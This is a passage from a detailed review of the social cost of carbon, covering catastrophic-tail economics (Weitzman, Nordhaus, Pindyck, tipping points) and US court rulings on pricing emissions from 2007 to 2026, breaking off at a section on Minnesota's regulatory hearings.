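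Adding the fourth value to the average would count the worst runs twice, because the average already includes them. But the two numbers do give a minimum for those runs' share of the average. The worst 5 percent must average at least $65, so they contribute at least $3.25 of the $21 average, or about 15 percent. The true share could be much larger. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail. Quiggin also points out that the UN climate panel calls anything with a chance of up to 5 percent "extremely unlikely," a label that would cover most of the risks people insure against, including car crashes.

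Regulatory analyses used the fourth value to show how a rule would look if climate change turned out worse than expected. Using it as a price is harder to defend, because a defendant who paid $65 a ton would pay more than the harm modeled in 19 out of 20 runs. Minnesota's regulators later had to decide whether to keep it.

The EPA's 2023 report dropped the fourth value and published only averages. Extreme outcomes now enter mainly through the random draws for climate, population and economic growth. A little more enters through Howard and Sterner's damage function, because some of the earlier studies behind it counted catastrophe. The EPA's discounting method gives extra weight to losses in futures where people have stayed poor, which serves part of the fourth value's purpose. However, the damage modules mostly leave out abrupt changes such as a collapse of the Atlantic's circulation.

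Very high climate sensitivity is also now considered less likely than it was in 2010. The 2010 estimates gave a 5 percent chance that it exceeded 7°C, but by 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the top of its 90 percent range at 5°C. The rise in the federal figure from $51 to $190 therefore did not come from a larger allowance for extreme climate sensitivity.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

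All these methods assume that the average converges as modelers include more bad outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that it may never converge. His argument begins with how much an extra dollar matters to people who have lost almost everything.

Weitzman used a standard formula for well-being, in which C is consumption and η is the elasticity from the Ramsey rule:

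U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because η is the same for rich and poor. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−η). If today's consumption is set at 1 and η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's.

Weitzman then asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one more unit in about two centuries. Let y be the growth in consumption until then, on a logarithmic scale, so that future consumption is e^y. Let f(y) be the probability density of each value of y, and β the discount for time preference. The answer is β times expected marginal utility:

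E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

If growth follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this has a finite value, β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman called k. Allowing for the chance that s is larger than estimated turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has a similar middle but a fatter tail.

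In a fat tail, probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially as losses grow. Here, the probability density of a fall of size x on the logarithmic scale eventually shrinks like x^−(n+k), while marginal utility grows like e^(ηx). Suppose n+k is 10 and η is 2. Between x = 10 and x = 20, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000, but marginal utility rises by a factor of about 485 million. The mismatch grows further into the tail, so the integral has no finite value. More data raises n, but no finite amount makes the integral finite.

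An infinite price is useless, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption, D, below which people die. The floor depends on λ, the amount of consumption that people would require in return for accepting a small extra risk of death, per unit of risk:

D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

For an individual, λ is about 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption when η is 2. For the end of civilization, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how high. By the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ grows, for any given n and k. The floor keeps the result finite, but the result then depends on where the analyst sets the floor.

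In one of Weitzman's examples, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Before any discounting, people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it if λ is 1,000, but 33 percent if λ is 100. Two expert witnesses who agreed on the probability and on people's aversion to risk could therefore differ by 50 percentage points of consumption because they chose different values of λ.

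As evidence that climate change has a fat tail, Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity and read them as giving a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C of warming and about a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. When he included further warming from methane and carbon dioxide released by thawing soils, the thresholds for those same probabilities rose to 10°C and 20°C. He called the results extremely crude and considered that part of his point. He named about half a dozen other possible disasters to which the theorem might apply, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems." He thought climate change was the most worrying, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

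### The conditions Nordhaus identified

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis fails. An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), works through the conditions.

The first is that marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found this unrealistic. Weitzman's formula for well-being implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption, even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^20. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

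Expected marginal utility is infinite only if the tail is also fat enough relative to the degree of risk aversion, η. Nordhaus simplified the problem by assuming that, at very low consumption, the probability density is proportional to C^k, where a higher k means a thinner tail. This k is different from Weitzman's. Multiplying the density by marginal utility gives C^(k−η), so expected marginal utility is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. If k is 3, for example, it is infinite only if η is at least 4, which is higher than most economists would accept.

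To estimate k, Nordhaus used data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars, revolutions and commodity shocks. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Both estimates suggest that the theorem does not apply when η is 2.

The second estimate is weaker than it looks. Its standard error is 0.75, so a k of 0.9 is within two standard errors, and at that value the theorem would apply with an η of 2. Nordhaus acknowledged that the true error is larger because the periods overlap. The most extreme observations also all come from Liberia. During a national disaster, other countries can trade, send aid and take in refugees, so these data provide little evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once.

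Nordhaus had a stronger objection to Weitzman's climate numbers. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies, which gives a weak study's wide margin of error the same weight as a strong study's narrow one. In Nordhaus's example, averaging the margins of a study with 10 observations and a study with 10,000 gives a result about 18 times too wide. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C. That limit would cut off the tail of the distribution, so the expected loss would no longer be infinite.

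Weitzman had already answered this last point. A limit on temperature does not limit losses much if nobody knows what high temperatures would do. DICE's standard damage curve grows with the square of the warming, so a loss of 1.5 percent of world output at 2.5°C becomes less than 9 percent at 6°C. As Cai recounts, Weitzman later suggested a curve with a loss of half of world output at 6°C. Economists cannot use data to choose between the two curves, because nobody has observed an economy in a world that hot.

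Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. Any reasonable limit on losses or on marginal utility makes the answer finite, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form. A milder problem remains, which Nordhaus called weak tail dominance. The answer eventually settles, but it depends heavily on how far into the tail the analyst goes. He compared this to choosing how far from a fault line to allow building. Planners who consider only the worst earthquake in a century might choose 100 meters. The tail matters little if considering rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, but the choice of where to stop matters a great deal if the distance keeps growing for a long time before it levels off.

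In 2010, the Interagency Working Group cited the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus, along with two other studies that disagreed about the size of the premium for catastrophic risk, and left the matter to further research. An agency can handle weak tail dominance by publishing a range of estimates, but a court setting damages would have to choose how far into the tail to count, and each side would have a financial reason to propose a different cutoff.

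### Pindyck's survey of experts

Another economist, Robert Pindyck of MIT, concluded that integrated assessment models are poorly suited to estimating the social cost of carbon. In *The social cost of carbon revisited*, Pindyck (2019) instead surveyed experts on the probabilities of different economic losses from climate change, including a loss of 20 percent or more of GDP, without asking what would cause them. He also asked how far emissions would have to fall to avert such an extreme loss.

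Pindyck divided the present value of the extreme loss by the total emission cuts needed to avert it. If preventing the risk is worth $100 trillion today and requires cutting a trillion tons, each ton is worth $100. This is an average over all the tons cut, whereas the federal figure is the harm from one more ton. The average is easier to understand, and calculating it does not require tracing a tiny change through a model. But it assigns every ton the same value, even if later cuts reduce the risk much more than the first ones.

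The answers implied a social cost of carbon of $200 a ton or more, with large differences between experts. When Pindyck removed outliers and focused on experts who were confident in their answers, the estimate fell to between $80 and $100, still well above the federal figure at the time.

The obvious objection to relying on expert opinion is that an expert who puts the chance of losing a fifth of GDP at 10 percent has no record of similar cases to check that figure against, and averaging hundreds of such answers does not create one. Trimming outliers makes sense if they are mistakes, but in a survey about extreme events, the highest answers may come from the people who have thought hardest about such events. Experts who are confident in their answers are not necessarily accurate either. Here, the decision about whose answers to keep changed the price by at least a factor of two, and the same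 problem arises with surveys of AI risk.

The models are open to a similar objection, since DICE's allowance for catastrophe also came from a survey. As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed keeping the models and using expert elicitation to calibrate them. This keeps the links between emissions, warming and loss explicit, so a critic can challenge each one. Pindyck's method makes the experts' opinions easier to see but gives a critic less to examine, because the experts do not have to explain how the loss would occur.

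### Tipping points and the newest tail estimates

A modeler can also represent specific physical events instead of a generic catastrophe. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), by Simon Dietz and colleagues, combined earlier work on eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, melting ice sheets and a weakening Atlantic circulation. Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent in the main estimate, with roughly a 10 percent chance of more than doubling it. A 25 percent increase would raise the EPA's estimate from $190 to nearly $240.

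Other models give a far larger effect. In his 2025 review, Cai describes a 2016 study with Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek in which five tipping points, where passing one could make others more likely, raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The model's formula for well-being also separated people's dislike of risk from their impatience, so society could pay more to avoid disaster without discounting the future differently. By contrast, Nordhaus found in 2019 that the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet added little to the cost of climate change. Cai considers the two results consistent when tipping points do not affect one another, which suggests that the interactions matter a great deal, but they are also among the hardest things to check. Tol is skeptical of models that include random shocks and cites work showing that they tend to be badly calibrated.

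In Cai's models, the social cost of carbon is high before a tipping point because cutting emissions might still prevent or delay it. Once the world passes the tipping point, the figure drops immediately, even though most of the damage is still to come. The figure measures the harm that one more ton adds, and an extra ton can no longer cause an event that is already under way. A court that used the current figure to price past emissions could therefore award less after a disaster had begun than before it. However, the figure can jump instead if passing one tipping point makes others more likely.

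In his 2025 collection of published estimates, Tol describes the distribution as having a thick, perhaps fat, right tail. If a study assumes that 2.5°C of warming costs an extra 1 percent of output, the median estimate rises by about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, while the 95th percentile rises by about $33. Time preference also affects the tail more than the median. A party who wants a higher catastrophe figure can therefore get one by disputing only the discount rate or the damage from moderate warming.

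## How the federal figure was adopted, changed, withdrawn and reviewed in court

A lost lawsuit led the federal government to set a common price on carbon dioxide emissions. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a fuel-economy standard because officials had assigned zero value to the carbon dioxide emissions it would prevent. Palenik's *The Social Cost of Carbon in the Courts* traces the Interagency Working Group, which set the common price, to that ruling. Congress never wrote the group's figure into law, so later presidents could withdraw or restore it without legislation, and they did. Meanwhile, judges had to decide when an agency must use the figure, when it may, and who can sue over it.

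### Official changes from 2010 to 2026

President Obama convened the working group in 2009. It published its first values in 2010 and revised them in 2013 and 2016. Agencies used these values mainly in the cost-benefit analyses they must prepare for large regulations, such as those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group through Executive Order 13783 and withdrew its documents. Agencies could still price carbon dioxide, but they had to return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4. That October the EPA issued interim values of $1 and $6 for a ton emitted in 2020, compared with the group's central value of $42. The EPA had counted only domestic harm and used higher discount rates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that leaving out foreign harm made the estimates about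 seven times lower, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Legal Challenges to President Biden's Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases Estimates*.

Not every agency followed the EPA. In January 2020 the Department of Energy issued efficiency standards that largely kept the working group's approach, including its global values, and defended that approach at length. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* lists these standards alongside EPA rules from the same period that used domestic-only figures. Agencies in the same administration were therefore valuing a ton of emissions very differently.

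President Biden revived the group on his first day in office, January 20, 2021, through Executive Order 13990. He gave it 30 days to produce interim values and a year to produce final ones. The group published interim values, the old ones adjusted for inflation, in February 2021, but it never published final ones. The EPA did the scientific update itself and published its $190 estimate in November 2023. A month later the group told agencies to use whichever estimates they thought best suited to the task, so the government no longer had a single price by the time the presidency next changed hands.

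Biden had also widened the figure's role in September 2023, when he told agencies to consider it in budgeting, purchasing, making grants and setting administrative penalties. Because somebody has to pay a penalty, it is closer to a damages award than to a regulatory analysis.

On January 20, 2025, Trump disbanded the group again through Executive Order 14154 and told the EPA to consider abolishing the figure. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, signed detailed instructions in memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly required. Even agencies that had to count the tons should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties were "too great." In cases where a statute did require a price, which Clark expected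 to be "few to none," the agency should follow the 2003 circular and, where the law allowed, count only domestic harm.

Clark listed eight uncertainties. Most would be familiar to the economists who built the figure: future growth, population and technology, the link between warming and economic loss, and the choice of discount rate. Another was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which scientists regard as far more settled. Clark's main worry was that readers would compare uncertain climate figures with firmer compliance costs and trust both equally. That can happen, but leaving climate harm out of a dollar total has the same effect on the total as pricing the harm at zero, which the Ninth Circuit had objected to in 2007.

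Clark also wrote in the memorandum that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring an agency to price emissions. If a federal appeals court required it, the memorandum said, the agency should ask the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's reasoning in later cases.

In July 2025 a panel of five outside scientists appointed by the Department of Energy published a report arguing, among other things, that the social cost of carbon was too high and too uncertain. The report drew more than 59,000 comments. The department disbanded the panel in September, after two environmental groups sued. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts declared that the panel had broken the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. The judge did not address the groups' request to strike the report from the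 record.

In February 2026 the EPA went further and repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the danger. Under the Clean Air Act, that finding had required the agency to regulate vehicle emissions. The agency now argued that it had no authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them was costly and futile. Without a duty to limit emissions, the agency has little reason to calculate what they cost.

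The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that in 2024 the EPA found net benefits from adopting vehicle standards, and in 2026 it found net benefits from repealing such standards in three of the four scenarios it modeled. The two sets of analyses are hard to compare because they used different methods and the later one left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

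On the day the EPA published the repeal, seventeen health and environmental groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies. Eighteen young people, an electric-vehicle trade group, 24 states and several cities and counties also sued. Some challengers asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical work completed too late for public comment. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal during the case, and in July some of them asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could answer the reconsideration requests. The EPA opposed both motions. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on November 19.

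### Whether an agency may leave the harm unpriced

American judges usually review an agency's decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a deferential test of whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. An agency that does not want to price carbon dioxide therefore needs a defensible reason, and most of the litigation has been about which reasons are defensible.

The 2007 case *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* concerned fuel-economy standards for new vehicles, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to set at the "maximum feasible" level. The agency tightened the standard until going further would cost more than it was worth. Suppose the next step up costs manufacturers $100 million, saves drivers $90 million in fuel and avoids a million tons of carbon dioxide. The agency would take that step only if it valued avoided emissions at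 more than $10 a ton, so a value of zero would rule it out. The agency argued that published values varied too widely for it to use any of them.

The Ninth Circuit, in an opinion it amended in 2008, called this omission arbitrary. It reasoned that the right value was uncertain but certainly not zero. Uncertainty also could not explain leaving this effect out, because the agency had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as noise, congestion and energy security. The judges noted that several commenters had proposed $50 per ton of carbon (about $14 per ton of carbon dioxide), but they did not tell the agency to use that value.

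The ruling built on an idea from *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003), a case about 280 miles of new railway serving Wyoming coal mines. The Eighth Circuit had held that when officials can foresee the kind of harm a project will do, they must discuss the harm even if they are unsure of its extent.

Environmental groups then tried to extend the duty to individual mines, wells and pipelines. These rarely involve a large regulation, so no executive order calls for a cost-benefit analysis. The groups relied instead on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it but allows the agency to approve a harmful project.

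Their first big success was *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service*, which a federal judge in Colorado decided in 2014. The Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management had changed coal leases so that a company could explore for coal in a roadless area. The agencies' draft study applied the social cost of carbon. The final version dropped that calculation but kept the dollar value of the project's benefits, and said that no standard method existed for pricing the harm. The judge pointed out that a method did exist and that the agencies had used it in their draft. They had not given a good reason for dropping it, though they might have had one.

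*Montana Environmental Information Center v. Office of Surface Mining* (2017) went further, because the agency had not first included a carbon price and then deleted it. In its study of a mine expansion, the agency counted the expected payroll and $23.8 million a year in tax revenue, but only compared the emissions with the national total. The judge agreed with the agency that NEPA does not require a cost-benefit analysis, but held that it was still arbitrary to price the benefits and not the cost of the emissions when a tool for pricing that cost was available.

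The mining company then asked the judge to loosen the order blocking the expansion, which meant he had to weigh the public interest himself. The emissions came to 23.16 million tons, which at the working group's values would cost between $277 million and $2.5 billion a year, compared with $93 million in economic benefits. He decided the public interest favored keeping the order, though he let the company move a small amount of federal coal.

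This is a rare example of a judge using the figure to reach his own decision. He did not need to choose a single value because his range corresponds to roughly $12 to $108 a ton, and the costs would have exceeded the benefits at any price above about $4. A dispute about discount rates within the group's range therefore could not have changed the answer. The EPA's new domestic-only values could have changed it, because the benefits exceed the costs at $1 a ton, where the emissions cost about $23 million, but not at $6, where they cost about $139 million.

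Other trial judges read *High Country* narrowly. Palenik's survey covers several later cases in which an agency had calculated emissions but declined to price them.

| Case | Economic benefits in the agency's study | Result on pricing |
|---|---|---|
| *High Country* (Colorado, 2014) | Priced, with a carbon price deleted from the draft | Agency lost |
| *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (New Mexico, 2017) | No cost-benefit analysis | Agency won |
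| *Montana Environmental Information Center* (Montana, 2017) | Payroll and tax revenue | Agency lost |
| *Wilderness Workshop v. BLM* (Colorado, 2018) | Labor income and royalties | Agency won |
| *WildEarth Guardians v. Zinke* (District of Columbia, 2019) | Brief and mostly in words | Agency won |

The Montana and *Wilderness Workshop* rulings are hard to reconcile, because both agencies had put a dollar value on local economic gains. The judge in *Wilderness Workshop* reasoned that those gains were not the benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis. He or she also reasoned that the Bureau of Land Management had not relied on them, since it had not chosen the plan that would have maximized them. A second Colorado ruling in 2019, *Citizens for a Healthy Community v. BLM*, gave agencies wide discretion to price some effects and describe others, even though the study included a model of the regional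 economy. Agencies that won on pricing sometimes lost on other points. In *Zinke*, the judge found that the Bureau had broken the law by failing to add up the emissions from its leasing decisions.

Palenik concludes that a challenger probably has to show that the agency put dollar values on other effects and relied substantially on them. She also notes that this gives officials who want to avoid pricing emissions an incentive to say less about the economic benefits, which leaves the public with a worse study.

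The Ninth Circuit returned to the same Montana mine in 2022. In *350 Montana v. Haaland*, it ruled that the government had not adequately explained why the emissions were insignificant. The court declined the challengers' request to require the government to use the social cost of carbon.

The D.C. Circuit has mostly sided with agencies that decline to use the social cost of carbon. In its leading case, *EarthReports v. FERC* (2016), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had approved a natural gas facility without using the figure. The commission argued that economists did not agree on a discount rate for harm across generations, that the figure did not measure the physical effects of a particular project, and that there was no threshold for deciding how many dollars of harm were significant under NEPA.

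The third reason is the strongest. An official cannot judge whether $40 million in climate damage is significant unless someone has set a threshold for significance. The first reason is weaker because an agency can publish results at several discount rates. The challengers suggested this, but the judges took the suggestion as a sign that the tool was not accurate enough. On that reasoning, a claimant who admits to a range is worse off than one who offers a single number with false confidence.

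The D.C. Circuit left the question partly open. In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017), often called the Sabal Trail case, it sent a pipeline approval back and asked the commission to explain whether it still held the position it had taken in *EarthReports*. In *Appalachian Voices v. FERC* (2019), the court again accepted the commission's refusal to use the figure, and added that the challengers had not proposed another way to weigh the emissions. In *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (2021), the challengers argued that a federal NEPA regulation required the commission to use the social cost of carbon or some other accepted method when it lacked complete information. The court found that the commission had not properly answered this argument and ordered it to do so.

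### Whether an agency may use the figure

Industry had much less success against an agency that chose to use the price. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy*, a refrigeration company and two trade associations challenged new efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. The department had to show that the standards were economically justified, and it had counted the value of avoided carbon dioxide emissions as a benefit.

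The challengers relied on complaints from the US Chamber of Commerce that the government had not disclosed who had worked on the figure, that outside experts had not reviewed some of the models' inputs, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. They also argued that Congress had not allowed the department to consider environmental benefits at all, and that it was unfair to compare global benefits with costs to the United States alone.

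The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected every argument in August 2016. It held that the energy statute allowed the department to count environmental benefits. It also accepted the department's fairly short answer on the quality of the figure. The department had acknowledged the uncertainties, cited the peer-reviewed research behind the models, and referred readers to the working group's 2010 report for the choice of inputs. The court also found it reasonable to compare global benefits with national costs, because climate change is a global problem.

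The complaint about damage functions deserved more attention than it got. The working group itself had kept the three models' functions only because it saw no better option. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, however, the department only had to show that it had considered the objection and had a reason for going ahead, not that the functions were right.

*Zero Zone* came less than a month after *EarthReports*, and the two results are compatible because each court deferred to the agency before it. A claimant in a damages case could cite *Zero Zone* as evidence that reasonable officials relied on the figure, but the ruling does not establish that a ton of carbon dioxide does that much harm.

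### Whether an agency may count only domestic harm

The most direct ruling on the switch to domestic values was about methane, a stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, for which the working group had published a separate price. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management limited the amount of natural gas that companies could leak or burn off on federal land. It repealed most of the rule in 2018, using a domestic-only value for methane that made the lost climate benefits look much smaller.

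California, New Mexico and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2020 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers struck down the repeal in *California v. Bernhardt*. The Bureau had argued that Executive Order 13783 required the change. The judge answered that the president could withdraw the working group's documents but not change the science and economics behind them. She also found that the domestic value left out some of the harm that climate damage abroad does to Americans, including harm to citizens and soldiers living overseas, to companies with foreign property or suppliers, and to national security. Economists had warned that the models could not produce a reliable domestic share, and the Bureau had not dealt with the problem.

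Her ruling is the strongest judicial support for the working group's approach, but it had little practical effect. She delayed it for 90 days, and within that period a federal judge in Wyoming struck down the original 2016 rule, partly because the Bureau had failed to consider the rule's domestic costs and benefits separately. An agency could satisfy both judges by publishing a domestic figure next to the global one and explaining which it relied on.

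Courts may no longer have to defer to an agency on whether Congress has allowed it to count harm to foreigners. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If the statute allows the agency to count that harm, the agency still chooses between the two figures, subject to the usual test. The same division between court and agency would apply to any official catastrophe figure that included deaths outside the United States.

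### Challenges to the figure before anyone applies it

Two groups of Republican-led states, headed by Missouri and Louisiana, sued to block Biden's interim values without waiting to challenge a particular rule. Among other things, they argued that the president had taken a power that belonged to Congress, that the working group should have asked for public comment, and that several environmental statutes allow agencies to consider only domestic effects.

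The states first had to establish standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, by showing a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's actions, and a good chance that a ruling would help. A federal judge in Missouri dismissed the first case in August 2021. She reasoned that agencies weigh so many things when they write a rule that it was "sheer speculation" to predict how the carbon values would affect the states.

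In Louisiana, Judge James Cain took the opposite view. The states help run several federal environmental programs, and he thought the values would make those programs more expensive and reduce state income from oil and gas. His main example was a federal plan for controlling ozone, for which the EPA had used the interim values in its cost-benefit analysis. The government replied that the plan was not based on the values. The Trump administration had proposed nearly the same plan using its own much lower figures.

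In February 2022 Cain barred the administration from using the interim values and told it to go back to measuring domestic harm and using the higher discount rates. The White House budget office identified at least 38 rules that the order would delay. About five weeks after the order, the Fifth Circuit suspended it because it thought the states probably lacked standing. The Supreme Court refused to intervene.

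Both lawsuits ended without a ruling on the figure itself. The Eighth Circuit rejected Missouri's appeal in October 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it a year later. The Fifth Circuit dismissed Louisiana's case in April 2023, finding that the president's order did not force any agency to use the values in a regulation. If an agency did use them in a rule that hurt the states, the states could challenge that rule.

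The decisions make sense for a number that officials consult alongside many others. They also protected the figure from scrutiny, because by the time anyone could sue over a rule, the carbon price was one part of a long analysis that the agency could defend on other grounds. A defendant whose damages were calculated by multiplying tons by dollars per ton would not have this difficulty in challenging the price, because the damages would be the injury and a lower price would reduce them.

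### What Seven County changed

The Supreme Court made NEPA challenges much harder in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted regulators for not fully studying the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.

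Under the ruling, an agency no longer has to study separate projects outside its authority, so its analysis may include fewer tons of emissions. Most of the carbon dioxide from a coal mine, for example, comes from burning the coal somewhere else. If a study falls short, a judge should leave the project's approval in place unless the missing analysis might have led the agency to reject the project. Judges should also defer most when an agency makes predictions or scientific judgments, as it does in most of the steps in calculating a social cost of carbon.

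A second case named *Sierra Club v. FERC*, decided in September 2025, concerned the commission's approval of a 32-mile pipeline to a new gas-fired power plant in Tennessee. The plant would replace a coal-fired unit. Because gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal, the commission credited the pipeline with a net reduction in emissions. The Sierra Club objected that the coal unit would close by 2035 anyway, so the gas plant's emissions from 2036 to 2045 would be additional.

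In *Sierra Club v. FERC*, Walker (2025), writing for the court, accepted the commission's view that the coal unit might run for longer if nothing replaced it. He conceded that the commission could perhaps have taken a different approach, but held that its choice was reasonable. The Sierra Club also objected that the commission had reported yearly emissions without totaling them, and Walker answered that anyone with a calculator could add them up.

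The case was not about the social cost of carbon, but the choice of baseline matters at least as much as the price per ton. The pipeline adds ten years of emissions if the coal unit would have closed anyway, but reduces emissions if the unit would have kept running. A court that leaves this choice to the agency is unlikely to insist on a particular price per ton. Walker also wrote that the era of searching NEPA review was over, "or at least it should be," but Cornelia Pillard, one of the three judges, did not join that part of the opinion.

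The challengers' 2021 victory in *Vecinos* has also lost much of its value, because it depended on regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in February 2025.

*Seven County* had less effect on the rulings on fuel economy and refrigerators, because those cases arose under an energy statute that requires officials to consider costs and benefits when setting standards, while NEPA only requires them to study effects. The argument in *High Country* may also still apply in a weaker form. An agency must give a reasonable explanation for its decision, and pricing only the effects that favor a project can be unreasonable even under a deferential test. But the agency can now more easily answer that it had a reason for leaving out a price, or that the missing price would not have changed its decision.

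Clark's memorandum gives every agency such a reason, and the pending D.C. Circuit cases could test it. In September 2026 health and environmental groups challenged the EPA's repeal of carbon limits for power plants, arguing that the agency had removed the limits without replacing them and had downplayed the harm from higher emissions. The court had not ruled by October 5 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*). Because the limits came from the Clean Air Act, the special deference that agencies receive on environmental studies under *Seven County* should matter less here than in pipeline cases.

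### Whether any court has found a value correct

None of these courts decided that a particular dollar value was the true cost of a ton of carbon dioxide. The Ninth Circuit ruled out only zero. The Seventh Circuit found it reasonable for the department to use the working group's values, and it could have upheld other values on the same reasoning. The Montana judge used a range and did not need to choose a value within it.

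Gonzalez Rogers and Cain came closest. Gonzalez Rogers treated the working group's global approach as the better science, but she struck down the repeal without ordering the Bureau to adopt a price. Cain ordered the government to use a method based on domestic harm and specified discount rates. His order was in force for only about five weeks. It rested on his view of the president's legal powers, and he had not heard economists testify about which discount rate was right.

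The procedure made a finding unlikely. In these cases, judges normally work from the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses. When they find a mistake, they usually send the decision back to the agency, which can adopt a new number, keep the old one with a better explanation, or abandon the project. A judge or jury awarding damages cannot send the question back to an expert agency.

### How closely judges should examine the economics

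Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, ran the White House's regulatory review office when the working group published its first values. In *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change* (2022), he argued that judges should review whether officials considered the main evidence, answered serious objections and explained any change of course. In his view, judges should not decide economic questions themselves, such as whether the discount rate should be 2 or 3 percent.

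This approach would catch many of the errors in the cases above. A judge needs no training in economics to see that an agency priced noise but not carbon dioxide, or that it called a calculation impossible after performing it. But choosing a discount rate is partly a value judgment, so different judges would probably choose different rates, and agencies would then face different carbon prices in Denver and Chicago.

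Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018) that judges can review an agency's economics and should do so more actively. The history of the carbon figure supports their argument. Courts defer to agencies on the assumption that their numbers reflect expertise, but the fall from $42 to between $1 and $6 in 2017 followed an executive order, and no new research on climate damage justified it. Under a very deferential test, the same judge could have upheld both the Department of Energy's global values and the EPA's domestic ones in the same year.

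Judges could review the figure more closely without choosing it themselves. They could require an agency to publish its results at several discount rates, show domestic and global harm separately, and explain why its preferred value differs from the one it used before. They could also ask whether the decision would change at any plausible price, as the Montana judge in effect did. That test is useful for a yes-or-no decision, but it would not have helped him if he had needed to order the mining company to pay for its 23 million tons, because his lowest and highest totals were more than $2 billion apart.

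## The Minnesota hearing that tried the figure on the evidence

The federal judges who reviewed the social cost of carbon worked from agency files, but Minnesota's utility regulators had experts testify and face cross-examination in two cases about twenty years apart. In the second, a judge had to decide whether the federal figure was better supported than the alternatives.

Both cases arose from a 1993 state law, whose current text appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Resource Planning; Renewable Energy* (2025). The law requires the state's Public Utilities Commission, "to the extent practicable," to set a range of environmental costs for each method of generating electricity. Utilities must take that range into account when they propose what to build or buy. According to the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *In the Matter of the Quantification of Environmental Costs* (1998), a 1991 law had made utilities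 pay for environmental costs as part of the price of the energy they bought. In 1993 legislators repealed that requirement and made environmental cost a factor in planning instead.

### The first values and the 1998 appeal

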